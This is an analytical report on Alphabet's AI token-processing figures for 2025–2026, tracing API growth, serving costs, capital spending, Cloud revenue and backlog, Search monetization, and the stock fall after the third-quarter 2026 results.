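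At I/O in May 2026, Pichai said Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in total and 19 billion a minute through its API. The API rate comes to 821 trillion a month, or 26% of the total. API tokens had grown 2.7-fold since October, and the rest, mostly from Google's own products, had grown 2.4-fold. Nearly three quarters of the added tokens came from outside the API. Most tokens therefore still had no price in 2026, but paid use was growing at least as fast as free use.

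Alphabet updates the API rate every quarter. Five of the six rates below are from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), and the sixth is the one Pichai gave in May.

| Announced | API tokens per minute | API tokens per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 302 trillion |
| February 2026 | over 10 billion | 432 trillion |
| April 2026 | over 16 billion | 691 trillion |
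| May 2026 | 19 billion | 821 trillion |
| July 2026 | about 22 billion | 950 trillion |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 1,382 trillion |

By October 2026, customers alone were processing about 1.38 quadrillion tokens a month, more than Google's total count a year earlier. Developers choose to send these requests, so Google could not have produced this growth by adding AI to Search.

Longer requests explain some of the growth in tokens. On OpenRouter, tokens per request roughly quadrupled in a little under two years, or slightly more than doubled each year. If Google customers' requests lengthened at the same pace, the number of requests also about doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. The number of requests could have grown less than that, since agents spread quickly in 2026 and use many tokens per task.

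Heavy use also spread to more companies. As of October 2025, nearly 150 Cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens in 12 months. Pichai put the number of customers above a trillion at 330 in April 2026 and nearly 500 in July. Some of those customers will have passed a trillion only because their requests got longer.

Search's share of the other three quarters of the total is not public. Barclays thought AI Overviews produced most of the growth in early 2025, and nothing Alphabet has published since confirms or refutes this.

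### Was growth slowing?

On 10 October 2025, the day after Google announced a monthly count of 1.3 quadrillion tokens, Tunguz (2025) asked in *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* why the count's monthly gain had fallen from 250 trillion tokens to 107 trillion. He suggested four possible causes. Google might be limiting free users because they cost too much to serve, or it might not have enough data centres. The mix of internal and external use might have changed, or Google might have found ways to do the same work with fewer tokens, such as better caching.

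He used announcement dates, but the slowdown and the growth rate over the next interval both depend on whether the count actually reached 1.3 quadrillion in July, August or September. The next interval ends with the 3.2 quadrillion that Pichai announced in May 2026. By announcement dates, the count rose by about 270 trillion a month over those seven months, faster than in either of Tunguz's periods. The table instead uses measurement dates and assumes that the 2026 figure was for April, as the 2025 I/O figure was.

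| Month the count reached 1.3 quadrillion | Added per month since June 2025 | Added per month from then to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 320 trillion | 211 trillion |
| August 2025 | 160 trillion | 238 trillion |
| September 2025 | 107 trillion | 271 trillion |

If the month was September, Tunguz had spotted a real dip in growth, which later recovered. If it was July, growth was still speeding up when he wrote and slowed later. Alphabet could settle this by naming the month.

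Percentage growth slowed whichever month is right. The count grew by about 43% a month between April and June 2025, and by 10% to 14% a month between that summer and April 2026. It rose nearly sevenfold in the year to April 2026, after rising fiftyfold the year before. Growth had to slow at some point, since another fiftyfold year would have taken the count to 24 quadrillion. The count rose by an average of 227 trillion tokens each month from April 2025 to April 2026, close to the average of 250 trillion between April and June 2025.

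The API rate shows no slowdown. It rose by 43%, 60% and 38% between successive quarterly announcements. Alphabet put the next increase at 40%, though the rounded figures of 22 and 32 billion would give 45%. But this series starts in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the summer that worried Tunguz.

The shortage of data centres has the most support of his four explanations. In February 2026, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai expected to "go through the year in a supply-constrained way", and in July he said the company was still short of capacity. In October he said that even with limited computing power, use of the new Gemini 4 Argon model had grown 3.5 times as fast in its first week on Google's developer platform as use of Gemini 3 had. That comparison comes from *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call published on NetEase (网易). If Google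 was turning work away, the token count measured how much it could process, and demand was higher.

The evidence for limits on free users comes a year too late to apply to the 2025 token counts. According to Rijo, Google removed its Flash and Pro models from free Gemini accounts on 9 October 2026, leaving only Flash-Lite, the lightest model. Google gave no reason.

Internal use may account for a larger share of the growth in tokens than of the total. Between March and May 2026, internal use of Google's developer tools raised the monthly total by at least 75 trillion tokens, if Google counts them. That increase was only about 2% of May's total but perhaps 15% of the growth over those two months. No comparable figures exist for 2025.

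Alphabet has reported large reductions in its cost per token, but a cheaper token still counts as one token. Better caching might not lower the count either, because Google's count for a single request includes cached tokens.

### How much hardware does a token need?

On the February call Pichai said that Google had cut "Gemini serving unit costs by 78% over 2025". Serving means running the model for users. He credited improvements to the models, greater efficiency and fuller use of the machines. He did not define a unit, but if it was a token, Google could serve about 4.5 times as many tokens for the same money at the end of the year as at the start.

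This allows a rough estimate of how much Google's spending on inference grew. Lambert's chart reading for December 2024 was 90 trillion tokens. Google has not published a figure for December 2025, but the counts on either side of it suggest about 2 quadrillion, which is a 22-fold increase. At 22% of the earlier unit cost, the bill would have grown

22 × 0.22 ≈ 4.8 times.

That is close to the fourfold annual growth in computing capacity that Vahdat told Google's staff they needed. Those who read the counts as evidence of demand were right that growth on this scale requires more machines, even after large efficiency gains. But using the 22-fold rise in tokens to estimate the increase in hardware would have overstated it by a factor of more than four.

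Costs continued to fall in 2026. Pichai said in April that Google had cut the cost of core AI responses in Search by more than 30% since moving them to Gemini 3, and in July that an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since launch. Both figures are per response, so they already include the effect of any change in the number of tokens in an answer. Google also introduced an inference chip, TPU 8i, with 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, so a fixed amount of work would need a little over half the spending on chips.

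Alphabet's capital expenditure more than doubled, from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later. Growth in the monthly token count can't account for much of this increase. Up to April 2026 the count was rising by about the same number of tokens each month as in the spring of 2025, and the cost per token was falling. Reducing the cost implied by Barclays' estimate by 78% gives $0.11 to $0.28 per million tokens. At that rate, 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would cost $4 billion to $11 billion a year, while Alphabet planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. The comparison is loose, but errors in the estimate can't easily explain such a large gap.

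The rest of the money has other uses. In February Ashkenazi listed Google DeepMind's development of new models first, then Google's consumer and advertising services, Cloud customers and Alphabet's smaller ventures. Renting chips to Cloud customers who run their own models requires capital expenditure, but the count may not include those customers' tokens.

In 2026 Google also began selling complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centres. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said it had more than 100 significant TPU customers (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). These sales bring in revenue without adding to Google's token count, and Alphabet holds the hardware as inventory until delivery. According to 网易, Alphabet also planned to use more of other companies' computing capacity in the last quarter of 2026,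 so it would process some tokens without adding servers of its own.

An outsider can't tell how much of the spending the tokens justify without knowing how Alphabet divides its computing capacity among training, its own products, API customers and rented chips. Alphabet discloses how its spending is split between servers and buildings, about 60% to 40% at the end of 2025, but not how its capacity is divided among these uses.

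### Did revenue follow?

In Google Cloud it did. Growth sped up in every quarter after the 1.3 quadrillion announcement, and the backlog more than tripled.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue growth on a year earlier | Cloud backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 34% | $155 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | 48% | $240 billion |
| First, 2026 | 63% | over $460 billion |
| Second, 2026 | 82% | $514 billion |
| Third, 2026 | 103% | $561 billion |

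The first backlog figure comes from Pichai's statement in TipRanks' *Alphabet CEO touts double digit growth across every major part of business*. Alphabet also raised its spending. In February 2026 it planned capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, about twice the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025, and by October it had raised the range to $195 billion to $205 billion.

Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion, while API tokens more than quadrupled. Cloud also sells storage, office software and chips, so its revenue need not grow at the same rate as API tokens. Revenue from products built on Google's generative models is a closer match for token use. It was more than three times its year-earlier level in the third quarter of 2025, nearly five times in the fourth quarter and nearly nine times in the first quarter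 of 2026, though Alphabet still gave no dollar amount. Kurian added that companies using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, in the third quarter of 2025 were spending more than four times as much a year later. That increase is similar to the growth in API tokens.

The token rate is still a poor guide to revenue. At the 2025 list prices and the mixes of input and output used earlier, 32 billion tokens a minute would bring in about $2 billion to $18 billion a quarter, or between 6% and 60% of Cloud's revenue.

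Cloud was also making money. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Cloud's operating income as $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier. Its operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. These profits probably make the recent investment look better than it is, because a company deducts the cost of a server from profit over several years. In 2025 Alphabet's depreciation was $21.1 billion, less than a quarter of its capital expenditure.

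The backlog is strong evidence of demand for computing because customers have signed contracts for it. Alphabet expects to recognise just over 55% of it as revenue within 24 months, or about $154 billion a year, compared with $123 billion at Cloud's current pace. But some of the contracts are with companies that Alphabet partly owns. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's total backlog of $567.7 billion includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Alphabet's filing also lists $924.4 billion in purchase commitments.

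Search gives the critics better evidence. In the third quarter of 2026, queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, but revenue from Search and related advertising grew only 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Philipp Schindler, Alphabet's chief business officer, attributed the slowdown from the second quarter mainly to exchange rates, but also to the lower revenue from AI Mode queries. Pichai described the company's approach to Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". If Search accounts for most of the tokens outside the API, much of the count came from a product whose use was growing faster than its revenue. Alphabet could resolve the matter by publishing what it earns from an AI Mode query and from an ordinary one.

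The same results showed the strain on Alphabet's cash. Operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter and capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, so free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter. Without a $5.2 billion European fine, operating cash flow would have been about $47.5 billion, still less than capital expenditure. Stocks of TPU systems awaiting delivery also tied up cash. Alphabet had already raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

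Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 13% on 29 October, the day after the results. *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the loss in market value at more than $500 billion and cites the Associated Press as calling it the company's worst trading day in over 20 years. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, linked the fall to worries about AI spending.

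Capital expenditure alone can't explain the fall in Alphabet's stock. It was below the $55.1 billion that analysts had expected, and advertising revenue and operating income also missed forecasts, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that Cloud had done its job and that "the problem is everything else". The analyst Luke Lango argued that Alphabet's difficulty was paying for construction, not a lack of demand. Thomas Monteiro of Investing.com was more worried about profit. He said that AI spending had previously reduced only Alphabet's cash flow but was now reducing its profits too, and that the pressure would grow as depreciation rose.

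Ashkenazi told investors that capital expenditure would rise significantly again in 2027, but postponed the details until the next quarterly call. Wheatley and Gerut both put the 2027 figure at $300 billion or more.
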